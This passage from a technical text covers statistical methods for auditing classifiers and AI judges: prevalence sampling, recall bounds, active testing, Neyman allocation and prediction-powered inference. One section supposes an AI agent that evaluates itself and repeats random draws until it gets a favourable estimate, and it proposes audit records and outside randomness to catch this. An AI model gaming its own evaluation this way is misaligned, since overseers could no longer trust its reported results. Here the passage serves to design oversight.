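Pinterest also runs a daily audit that covers all the content people viewed, whether or not any model flagged it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) define prevalence as the share of views that went to content violating a policy. The company had found that user reports were an incomplete guide, partly because people don't report harmful content they went looking for. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports.

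An existing safety model gives each item a risk score s. In production, the chance p of drawing an item is proportional to

C · (s + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the running. Items without a score get a typical one, so new content isn't left out. The estimate is

Σ (C·Y / p) / Σ (C / p),

summed over the sampled items. The views cancel, so each sampled item in effect has a weight of 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.9 counts about 1.1 times and one with a score of 0.05 counts about 20 times. The score affects which items Pinterest checks but never serves as a label, so a change in the safety model or its threshold shouldn't move the estimate.

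In three policy areas, sampling by views and score yielded 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the prevalence figures, so they measured the gain in precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. With 10,000 labels, using the score made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without the score would take more than three times as many labels.

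The simulation also showed that relying too heavily on scores can make the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the estimate. Severely degrading the safety model's scores was less of a problem. It made the interval 63% wider but left the estimate within 0.3% of the truth on average.

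A language model labels the sampled items for less than a tenth of the cost of human review, which makes daily measurement affordable. But random sampling doesn't correct wrong labels. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports will be false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives and has people check a random subset of each day's sample. It corrects the published figure only when these checks suggest that the errors are large enough to matter.

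### Guarantees for small audits

Standard errors are unreliable when an audit finds few misses. If a 1% audit of the unflagged posts finds no violations, the usual formula gives an estimate of zero missed violations and a standard error of zero. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives limits that remain valid however small the audit is.

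Labels on flagged cases alone can't set an upper limit on the number of misses, because those labels would be the same even if every unflagged case were a miss.

Their guarantee for a random audit works by elimination. Suppose that the audit finds k violations. The method looks for the largest number of missed violations, M_U, for which an audit of that size would still have at least a 5% chance of finding k or fewer. If moderators have also read every flagged post and found M₁ violations, then with 95% confidence

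recall ≥ M₁ / (M₁ + M_U).

Finding 20 violations in 950 audited posts gives an M_U of about 285, so the classifier's recall is at least 58%.

The platform could promise that fewer than 100 violations went unflagged, and hence that recall is at least 80%, if it audited 281 unflagged posts and found no violations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no cleverer design could reduce this number by much. Any method that offers the same guarantee and reliably passes a perfect classifier must read at least 90 or so unflagged posts on average, even if it chooses each post using the previous labels. The classifier in the example misses 200 violations, so an audit of 281 posts would almost certainly find at least one, and the platform couldn't make the promise.

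A limit on missed cases can also be much weaker than it sounds. The researchers warn that if 1% of cases are relevant, a guarantee that missed cases make up at most 0.5% of the total allows recall as low as 50%. Among 100,000 posts with 1,000 violations, the classifier could miss 500 violations and still satisfy the guarantee.

In one worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for people to read. An audit of 300 excluded sentences finds no relevant ones, which implies that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. A second audit, of 500 selected sentences, finds 100 relevant ones, which implies at least 4,983 among all those selected. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, recall is at least 85%. If the first audit had found two relevant sentences, the lower limit on recall would have been 75%.

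These limits assume that auditors recognise every violation they read. If they might recognise only 80%, dividing the limit on the missed share by 0.8 allows for this.

The guarantees also require the platform to choose its classifier and threshold before anyone looks at the audit labels. If a team studies the missed violations and improves the classifier, it must draw a new audit sample to measure the new version, because the old labels influenced its design.

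Keeping labels separate in this way is hard when the outcome is rare. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides which lung-cancer patients a doctor needs to review. The study had 123 patients with known outcomes, of whom 28 died within two years. The researchers repeatedly split the patients into three groups, using one to adjust the model's scores, another to set its thresholds, and the third to test the system.

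For one model, adjusting the scores reduced the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%. Reliability is usually measured as the share of patients whose true outcome was among those the system considered possible, and this fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But of the patients who died, the system had released 39% without a doctor's review. A more cautious way of setting the thresholds cut this to 1.7%, mostly by sending 95.6% of all patients to a doctor. That method needed at least nine deaths in the group used for setting thresholds, and the average group had about seven. A larger group would have left fewer deaths for testing the result.

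### When obtaining a label means acting

A moderator can audit a post in a few seconds, but a lender audits a rejected applicant by making the loan, which can lose a lot of money. If 20% of rejected applicants would default and each default costs $3,000, then 500 trial loans to randomly chosen rejected applicants would lose about $300,000 to defaults, before counting interest from the borrowers who repay. The lender would learn the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 3.5 percentage points.

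A lender may still make more money overall by making some loans that look unprofitable. For example, suppose a new type of applicant is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%. Each repaid loan earns $200 and each default loses $800, so the lender breaks even at 80%. At the expected rate of 75%, each loan loses $50 on average. Twenty trial loans would lose about $1,000, but they would usually show which rate is right. If it is 90%, the next 1,000 loans would earn about $100,000.

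Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy when all applicants look the same. The lender starts with a belief about the repayment rate and updates it after each loan. Let p be the current estimate, n the number of outcomes behind it, c the break-even rate, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later profits worth less. The value of being in this position is

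V(n, p) = max { p − c + γ · [p · V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) · V(after a default)], 0 }.

The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, in units of the difference between a repayment and a default. The part in square brackets is the value of what the lender will know afterwards. The zero is the value of rejecting the applicant.

Wei proves that the lender should accept whenever p is above a threshold. The threshold starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. Early on, a loan is worth making at a small expected loss because its outcome will improve many later decisions. A follow-up conference paper, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), works out how quickly the threshold rises and extends the policy to applicants with different features. Its policies consistently earned more than the alternatives in experiments on synthetic and real data.

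Unlike a random audit, this policy accepts everyone until the estimate falls below the threshold and then accepts nobody, so a run of bad luck can leave it stuck like the greedy learner described earlier. Stopping can be the most profitable choice given what the lender knows, because measuring the model's error rate has no value in itself under this policy. An evaluator who wants to keep measuring it has to keep making some loans. Wei finds that the best policy also keeps making some loans if the lender cares only about average profit over an unlimited future, because any finite loss from experimenting then becomes negligible.

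### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long conducted both random and targeted audits. Its research programme randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year and examines them almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Separate operational audits select returns that look likely to owe more. For *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could both estimate unpaid tax and find the returns that owe more.

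The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a test population because the result was known for every return. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and estimated the average underpayment across the full set. Their own method groups returns by predicted underpayment, picks a group at random, with higher-prediction groups more likely to be picked, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, and the estimate weights each audited return accordingly.

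| How the method chose returns | How it estimated underpayment | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | Random sample | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random | Random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
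| Known probabilities that rise with the prediction | Weighting | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The researchers' method recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection and had almost no bias, but its estimate was much less precise. The typical error, combining bias and random variation, was about 31% for this method, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for the model-based estimate with some random audits. The last was therefore the best choice for getting the closest estimate for a single year.

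Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public agencies because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. In this experiment they could measure the bias only because they already had the result for every return. They suggest that a model might reduce the variance of the weighted estimate, as the doubly robust estimator described earlier does.

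### Objections to experimenting on people

The main ethical objection to random audits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. More than half of the random audits in this experiment led to no meaningful change. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers can see such audits as unfair and that the audits may make them less compliant later.

One reply is that better-designed randomness can remove most of the extra burden. When only the returns with the highest predictions were audited, 36.5% of audits produced no meaningful change, and the method with known probabilities raised this by only 1.1 percentage points. A second reply is that targeted audits depend on random ones. The IRS trains its main risk-scoring system on its random research audits, not its operational audits. Ending the random audits would therefore eventually make the targeted ones less accurate, and more of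 them would fall on compliant taxpayers.

Refusing to experiment also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. A lender that wrongly stops accepting a type of applicant keeps turning away people who would have repaid, and as Wei notes, the cost of rejecting them cannot be known.

These replies are weaker when a trial could seriously hurt someone. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan may damage their credit record, and a defendant released by lottery might injure a person who never agreed to take part. An evaluator can exclude the most dangerous cases from the lottery and accept a less precise estimate. If a lender makes no trial loans to the riskiest 5% of applicants, the audit can still measure the model's error rate on the other 95%. The error rate for the excluded group could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which widens the range for the overall error rate by 5 percentage points.

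## Letting a model choose which test cases to label

The audits in the previous section fixed each case's chance of being labelled before anyone saw a result. In active testing, a second model sets these chances, and each new label can change them for the next draw.

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 cases. It is wrong on 0.1% of 9,000 easy cases and on 30% of 1,000 hard ones, an overall error rate of 3.1%. If an evaluator can label only 100 cases and picks them at random, about 90 will be easy, and the classifier will usually have made no errors on those. The estimated error rate will have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half the true rate.

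If the evaluator instead labels the 100 cases on which the classifier is least certain, and these are all hard cases, the measured error rate will be around 30%, ten times the true rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that this overstatement will tend to be larger for overconfident models, so it can also mislead an evaluator who is choosing between models. Their method still favours hard cases, but it draws cases at random with known probabilities and then corrects the measured error rate for those probabilities.

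### The procedure

The model under test stays fixed. The evaluator starts with a pool of N unlabelled cases, a budget of M labels and a surrogate, which is a second model that estimates the probability of each possible label for each case.

1. Use the surrogate to predict the tested model's loss on every unlabelled case.
2. Give each of these cases a chance of selection proportional to its predicted loss, but never below a set minimum.
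3. Draw one case at random using those chances, and remove it from the pool.
4. Obtain its label, and record the loss and the chance with which the case was drawn.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable.
6. Repeat until there are M labels, then take a weighted average of the losses.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, the predicted loss is the total probability the surrogate gives to answers other than the tested model's. For example, if the tested model calls an image a shirt and the surrogate gives "shirt" a 70% probability, the predicted loss is 0.3. For squared error, the predicted loss is the squared difference between the two models' predictions plus the surrogate's uncertainty about the outcome.

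Active learning, an older technique, chooses which cases to label for training. It avoids cases whose outcomes are mostly noise, because they teach a model little. A test needs those cases, since the model's errors on them count as much as any others.

Kossen and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. To match the precision of random sampling, it needed about a quarter as many labels on two simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

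### The weights

Ordinary inverse probability weighting doesn't work here, because nobody draws the same case twice, so each later draw represents only what is left of the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, is

When a model chooses which test cases to label, the average loss on those cases can be a biased estimate of the average loss over the whole test pool. Weighting the losses removes this bias, provided every unlabelled case has some chance of being chosen at each step. The weighted estimate is: (1/M) Σ v_t · L_t, with v_t = 1 + (N − M)/(N − t) · [1 / ((N − t + 1) · q_t) − 1]. Here N is the number of cases in the pool, M is the number labelled, L_t is the loss on the t-th case chosen, and q_t is the probability of choosing that case from those still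 unlabelled.

Here t is the position of the draw, from 1 to M. L_t is the loss on the case drawn, v_t is its weight, and q_t is the probability of drawing it. Just before draw t, N − t + 1 cases are unlabelled, so 1/((N − t + 1) · q_t) is the case's probability under a uniform draw divided by its actual probability. This ratio is above 1 for cases where the surrogate predicted a low loss. The factor (N − M)/(N − t) shrinks the correction as the budget M approaches the pool size N. If M equals N, or if every draw is uniform, all the weights are 1.

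Suppose a model estimates the sizes of four tumours from scans, and the loss is its error in millimetres. Finding the error requires a radiologist to measure the tumour, and the budget covers two measurements.

| Tumour | Predicted error | True error | Chance of being drawn first | Weight if drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 mm | 6 mm | 50% | 0.67 |
| B | 3 mm | 4 mm | 30% | 0.89 |
| C | 1 mm | 1 mm | 10% | 2.00 |
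| D | 1 mm | 1 mm | 10% | 2.00 |

The true average error is 3 mm. Suppose the first draw is A. Without retraining, the predicted errors of the other three add up to 5 mm, so C has a 20% chance of being drawn next. If it is, its weight is 1/(3 × 0.2), or 1.67, and the estimate is (0.67 × 6 + 1.67 × 1)/2 = 2.83 mm. The unweighted average of those two errors is 3.5 mm.

Over all possible draws, the weighted estimate ranges from 2.50 to 3.18 mm and averages exactly 3 mm. Without the weights, the same draws would give an average estimate of 4.1 mm. Picking two tumours uniformly at random also gives an estimate that averages 3 mm, but any single estimate could be anywhere from 1 to 5 mm.

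The estimator is unbiased for the pool, which may differ from the deployment population. If the pool contains only posts that a classifier flagged, active testing will give a precise estimate of the error rate on flagged posts.

### The best sampling distribution

If the loss is never negative, the best chance of drawing each case is proportional to its true loss. In the example, A would have a 50% chance of being drawn first, B 33%, and C and D 8% each. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with these chances, the estimate would equal the pool's average loss after any number of draws. In practice, an evaluator can't set these chances without already knowing the losses, which would make the test unnecessary.

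Predicted losses are uncertain, which changes the best rule. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend making each case's chance of being drawn proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. Kossen and colleagues used the expected loss instead. If the loss is 0 or 1, the newer rule draws a case with a 25% chance of error 5 times as often as one with a 1% chance, rather than 25 times as often.

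The difference can be large. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the classifier with 9,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones, assuming the surrogate correctly predicts the error rate in each group.

| How the evaluator draws 100 cases | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 1.7 points |
| In proportion to expected loss | 1.7 points |
| The same, but each easy case has at least a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling | 0.8 points |
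| In proportion to the square root of expected squared loss | 0.8 points |

Sampling in proportion to expected loss gains nothing here, even with a perfectly informed surrogate. It usually gives an estimate close to 3.1%, but the sample has a 0.3% chance of including one of the nine errors among the easy cases. That error would have a weight of about 31 and raise the estimate by about 31 percentage points. Kossen and colleagues mostly report the median squared error over many repetitions, which these rare overestimates hardly affect.

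Giving every case a minimum chance of selection limits the damage from large weights. They set the minimum at a fifth of the uniform chance, which keeps the weights to roughly 5 or less. The minimum also prevents bias, because the estimate leaves out any case that can never be drawn. If the surrogate had predicted no error for tumour A and there were no minimum, tumour A would never be drawn, and the estimate would average 1.5 mm instead of 3 mm. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the bias is always the total loss on the excluded cases divided by N.

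### Averaging predicted losses instead

An evaluator can also use the surrogate's predictions as the estimate. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) average the predicted loss over every case in the pool and use the labels only to improve the surrogate. This is outcome modelling, described earlier, with actively chosen labels. The estimate uses no weights, so the evaluator can pick the most useful case each time without a random draw. The most useful cases are those where more labels would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty and where the tested model's loss is likely to matter.

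The estimate varies less because a single surprising label can't dominate it, but any systematic error in the surrogate becomes an error in the estimate. In the tumour example, the predicted errors average 2.5 mm, so without retraining, the estimate would stay at 2.5 mm however many tumours the radiologist measured. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that this bias matters more as the number of labels grows, because the random error shrinks.

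In one experiment, the tested model was trained to read handwritten digits on a set with no sevens, but the test pool included sevens. The surrogate-based estimate had a lower error than LURE, which sometimes jumped when it drew an ambiguous or mislabelled digit.

A second experiment used image classifiers whose test images resembled the training images. The surrogate was trained on 40,000 training images and the researchers didn't retrain it, so the surrogate-based estimate used no test labels. It was still more accurate than LURE with up to 50 labels. But with a fixed surrogate on the digits with the missing sevens, both methods did poorly. Relying on a surrogate trained only on old data means assuming that new cases behave like the old ones, and evaluators of a deployed model often want to check that assumption.

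### Cheap surrogates for language models

Retraining a surrogate after each label is impractical if the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made three economies:

- They put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it, so they could calculate all the predicted losses once, before the first draw.
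- They used surrogates smaller than the tested model.
- In some experiments they chose cases by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the tested model had to answer only the cases they selected.

The experiments compared LURE with uniform random sampling for budgets of up to 400 labels. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and detecting hate speech. LURE reduced squared error by a median of 32%.

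They don't report label savings, but their results allow a rough comparison. On financial news, with the larger Llama as both surrogate and tested model, 100 chosen labels gave about the same error as 200 random ones. Savings were smaller or absent elsewhere. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller Llama answered only 42% of questions correctly. When it was used to choose 100 questions for testing the larger one, the squared error was 23% higher than with random sampling.

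An evaluator normally runs a test only once, so they can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses from a single run to estimate its squared error. Their nominal 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each draw depends on earlier ones. Like the bootstrapped medical studies described earlier, it also can't account for kinds of error missing from the sampled cases.

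### Neyman allocation

The evaluator could instead divide the pool into groups, or strata, and sample at random within each. If stratum h has N_h cases whose losses have a standard deviation of σ_h, dividing the labels in proportion to N_h · σ_h, a rule called Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate. For the classifier with easy and hard cases, the rule assigns 38 of the 100 labels to the easy cases and 62 to the hard ones, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

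The evaluator doesn't know σ_h before collecting labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate it from how consistently a smaller model answers. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree in meaning form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata according to how much the answers vary. If p is the average share of answers that match the most common one, a stratum receives labels in proportion to

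N_h · (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).

The evaluator then averages the losses within each stratum and weights each average by the stratum's size. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every stratum gets at least one label.

The researchers counted how many labels each method needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Random sampling | Their method | Saving |
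|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

These savings are modest partly because the strata don't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. In a further test on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's. Dividing the labels among the strata using the true standard deviations, which requires knowing every answer, lowered this to 82.8%. At 100 labels the method appeared to beat this ideal division, which shouldn't be possible apart from rounding, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

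The constant 0.75 also limits how unevenly the method can sample. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, one stratum's sampling rate can be at most about 1.7 times another's, before rounding. This keeps the weights moderate. Two versions of LURE that the researchers adapted to free-form answers did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to extreme weights for questions that were easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

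### Turning questions into statements

Multiple-choice questions cause another difficulty, because each has its own options, so a model's uncertainty about one isn't directly comparable with its uncertainty about another. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) rewrite each question as a statement built from the option the model gives the second-highest probability. They then have a model classify the statement as true or false, and use its probabilities to decide which questions to label.

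They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions about biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA), 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 616 school science questions (ARC). The baseline was again random sampling, and they measured squared error with between 5% and 50% of each pool labelled. The best rule reduced this error by 53% on PubMedQA and by 33% on both MedQA and ARC, or about 40% overall. The paper doesn't report how many labels the rule would save.

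The 40% figure is for the best of nine selection rules, only two of which beat random sampling overall, and each result is an average of only ten runs. Sampling by the model's own uncertainty was among the rules that did not beat random sampling overall, and on PubMedQA its error was 4.5 times as large. The researchers say the best rule gives less weight to deceptively confident answers. But as printed, its formula makes the model more than three times as likely to select a statement it is 99% sure about as one it is 50% sure about. If the code matches the formula, the rule may work because it selects confident answers for checking.

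### Shared blind spots and wrong labels

The tested model itself is the surrogate that takes the least compute, but it is the least likely to expose its own confident mistakes. When Kossen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, the predicted loss on some images was too low by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of separately trained networks avoided most of these underestimates. On a dataset of clothing images, sampling by the tested network's uncertainty was worse than random sampling. The best surrogate there was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model that makes different mistakes.

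The estimate remains unbiased when the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the model, but the result of a single test can still be misleading. Suppose the model is confidently wrong on 100 of 10,000 cases, the surrogate is wrong in the same way, and each of these cases has the minimum chance of being selected, a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling. A sample of 100 labels has an 82% chance of including none of them, in which case the estimate misses a full percentage point of error. If the sample includes one, it adds about 5 points to the estimate.

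Wrong labels can have the same effect as confident mistakes. When Berrada and colleagues used the larger Llama to choose the film reviews for its own test, the squared error at 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random sampling. They inspected the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had the wrong label. The surrogate had predicted low losses for these reviews, so any that were drawn had both a high weight and a large, false loss. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. An evaluator can do this only if all the labels already exist, and must take care not to remove the model's real mistakes as well.

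Dropping the weights sometimes helps but introduces bias. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried picking a cluster of similar questions and then a question within it, which made some selection probabilities tiny. On PubMedQA, the weighted estimate had about 1.6 times the error of random sampling, and the unweighted estimate had about half the error of random sampling. On the school science questions, however, the weighted estimate was better.

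### Stopping when the estimate looks good

An evaluator who checks the estimate after every label may be tempted to stop when it gives the result they want. Suppose a model can be released only if its estimated error rate is at most 5%, and its true rate is 10%. If the evaluator labels 100 random cases, the model has a 6% chance of passing. If the evaluator also checks after 20 labels, and stops and passes the model when it has made at most one error, the chance rises to 40%.

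Active testing has the same problem, and the weights make it slightly worse because they depend on M. Farquhar and colleagues combine the draws using coefficients that can depend on N, M and each draw's position, but not on the data, so their proof no longer applies if the evaluator chooses M after seeing the losses. Stopping early for an unrelated reason, such as a radiologist falling ill, is harmless if the evaluator recalculates the weights with the smaller M. Anyone who wants to stop based on the results needs a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

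### Reusing cases chosen for another model

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator will want to reuse them for the next model. Suppose a second model has errors of 1, 1, 4 and 6 mm on tumours A to D. Its average error is 3 mm, the same as the first model's. But when the sample is chosen for the first model, the most likely pair is A and B. On those two tumours, the unweighted average error is 5 mm for the first model and 1 mm for the second.

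If the evaluator recorded the selection probabilities, the weights still give an unbiased estimate for the second model, provided its developers didn't use the labelled cases. But the estimate can be extremely imprecise, because the cases on which the second model does badly were unlikely to be selected. In this example, the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 13 mm and is below 0.7 mm just over half the time.

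Some methods don't produce selection probabilities. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) look for the best of many language models by always labelling the question on which the leading candidates' answers differ most. In tests on 23 datasets, this method identified the best model with up to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. Skipping questions on which the candidates agree saves labels, because those questions can't help to separate them. But the candidates could all be wrong on those questions, so the labelled set doesn't show how good the winner is. It may also be a poor test of a model released later, which could differ from the others on the questions that nobody labelled.

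### What a self-selecting agent must record

An AI agent that runs its own evaluation can choose the pool, the surrogate, the cases and the stopping point. Someone else can check its result only if it keeps the audit records described earlier, such as the model version and any selected cases that never got a label, along with:

- the full list of cases in the pool, with an explanation of how they were drawn from the deployment population;
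- the exact version of the surrogate and the definition of the loss;
- the budget M and any stopping rule, fixed before the first label;
- for each draw, its position and the selection probability of every case still in the pool;
- the random numbers used for the draws;
- every label and who or what provided it;
- every run, including those the agent abandoned.

A checker can recalculate each weight from the positions and probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues show that each weight is 1 on average, so an average far from 1 over a long run suggests a mistake in the probabilities or a very unrepresentative draw. The checker can also use the random numbers to confirm that the agent drew the cases it was supposed to.

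It is safer if someone else supplies those random numbers after the agent has committed to the pool and the sampling rule. Otherwise the agent could repeat the draw until it got a favourable estimate. If it tested the classifier with the 3.1% error rate ten times, using Neyman allocation and 100 labels each time, the lowest estimate would typically be about 2%, and the record of that run alone would look correct.

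## Combining human labels with machine judgements

In active testing, a second model mostly helps choose which cases people label. A language model can also act as a judge and label the cases itself. It can label every post for a small fraction of what moderators cost, which seems to remove the selection problem, but it makes mistakes that don't usually cancel out.

Suppose a judge reads all 10,000 posts in the earlier example, 600 of which break the rules. It catches 80% of the violations and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless posts. That makes 480 violations and 470 harmless posts, so the estimated violation rate is 9.5% instead of 6%. In general,

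share of cases the judge marks = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR,

where θ is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the judge's sensitivity, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases it marks. This judge overstates the violation rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it above that. If 60% of posts broke the rules, it would report 50%.

### Prediction-powered inference

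Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human labels to correct the machine's average. Let J be the judge's label and Y the human one. With N cases in total and human labels on n of them, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (Y − J).

The first sum covers every case and the second covers the human-labelled ones. The original version leaves the human-labelled cases out of the first sum, which makes little difference when there are few of them. If people label a simple random sample, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error, as *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The corrected estimate is then right on average, no matter how bad the judge is.

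Suppose moderators read 1,000 posts picked at random and find 68 violations. The judge flagged 105 of the same posts as violations, of which the moderators found 54 to be violations and 51 harmless. The human rate minus the judge's rate is (68 − 105)/1,000, or −3.7 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's estimate of 9.5% gives a corrected estimate of 5.8%.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version of the method adds a tuning parameter λ:

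(1/n) Σ Y + λ · [(1/N) Σ J − (1/n) Σ J].

The judge marked 10.5% of the sampled posts but only 9.5% of all posts, which suggests the sample contains slightly too many violations. The parameter λ sets how much of that 1-point excess to subtract from the human average. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is most precise when λ is Cov(Y, J) / Var(J), which is 0.5 in this sample.

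| Estimate | Violation rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 9.5% | ±0.6 points |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 6.8% | ±1.6 points |
| Tuned (λ = 0.5) | 6.3% | ±1.3 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 5.8% | ±1.6 points |

(The margins treat the 10,000 posts as a sample from a longer stream.) The judge agrees with the moderators on about 94% of posts, yet the original method gains nothing from it. Violations are so rare that the judge's 51 false positives are nearly as numerous as the 68 violations, and the differences vary as much as the labels themselves. The original method narrows the interval only if Var(J) < 2 · Cov(Y, J), which is the same as saying that the best λ is above 0.5. With the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction

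(1 − n/N) · r²,

where r is the correlation between human and machine labels. Here that is 33%, so the judge is worth about 500 extra human labels.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, review what the original method assumes:

- The cases with human labels are a random sample of all the cases.
- Nobody used those cases to train the model that makes the predictions.
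- The inputs the model needs are available for every case.

They tested the second assumption on 46,418 housing records, using predicted prices to help estimate four regression coefficients. When they trained the model on 1,000 separate records plus the 1,000 they later used for the correction, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time for three of the coefficients. When they trained it on the separate records alone, coverage was 88% to 97%. As warned earlier, fitting a model and averaging its errors on the same cases makes the correction too small and too certain. A team runs a similar risk if it adjusts a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a set of human labels and then uses the same labels for the correction.

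### Why the correction fails on selected cases

The first assumption fails if moderators read the 500 posts that the classifier flagged instead of a random sample. Of these posts, 400 are violations and 100 are harmless. The judge marks 320 of the violations and 5 of the harmless posts as violations, so the average human-minus-judge difference is (400 − 325)/500, or +15 points. Adding this to the judge's uncorrected rate of 9.5% gives a "corrected" violation rate of 24.5%, which is much further from the true rate of 6%.

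Tuning λ makes this worse. The best λ for the flagged posts is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 51% with a margin of about 3 points. A smaller λ gives more weight to the human average, and 80% of the flagged posts are violations.

The judge in this example is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged posts, but its average error still differs between the two groups. Most flagged posts are violations, and the only error it can make on a violation is to miss it. Almost all unflagged posts are harmless, so most of its errors there are false positives. The average difference on the unflagged posts is −4.5 points. Real judges may also have different error rates in the two groups, for instance if they tend to get the same posts wrong as the classifier.

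The repair is to weight each difference by one divided by the labelling probability:

(1/N) Σ [J + (S/π) · (Y − J)].

This is the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with the judge's label as the outcome prediction. Song and colleagues point out that the original method is the special case in which π is constant. It therefore lacks the doubly robust guarantee when labelling depends on the features.

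The weights still require a random audit of the unflagged posts. In a 10% audit, moderators should find about 4 violations that the judge missed and 46 or 47 harmless posts that it marked as violations. Each of these errors counts ten times, for a net correction of −425 posts. The flagged posts count once and contribute +75. The total correction is −350 posts out of 10,000, or −3.5 points, which lowers the judge's 9.5% to 6%.

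In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) add a tuned λ to this weighted form and prove that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one that uses the weighted human labels alone. They also derive versions for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUROC. One of their examples is a social-media company that hand-labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers.

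Tuning λ matters a great deal in the audit. Without a judge, the standard error of the estimated number of missed violations was 42. Using the judge with λ = 1 would raise it to 67, because each of the judge's false positives in the audit counts ten times. The best λ, about 0.26, would lower it only to 38, because a judge with a 5% false positive rate doesn't help much in counting violations that make up 2% of the unflagged posts.

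### When other information is missing too

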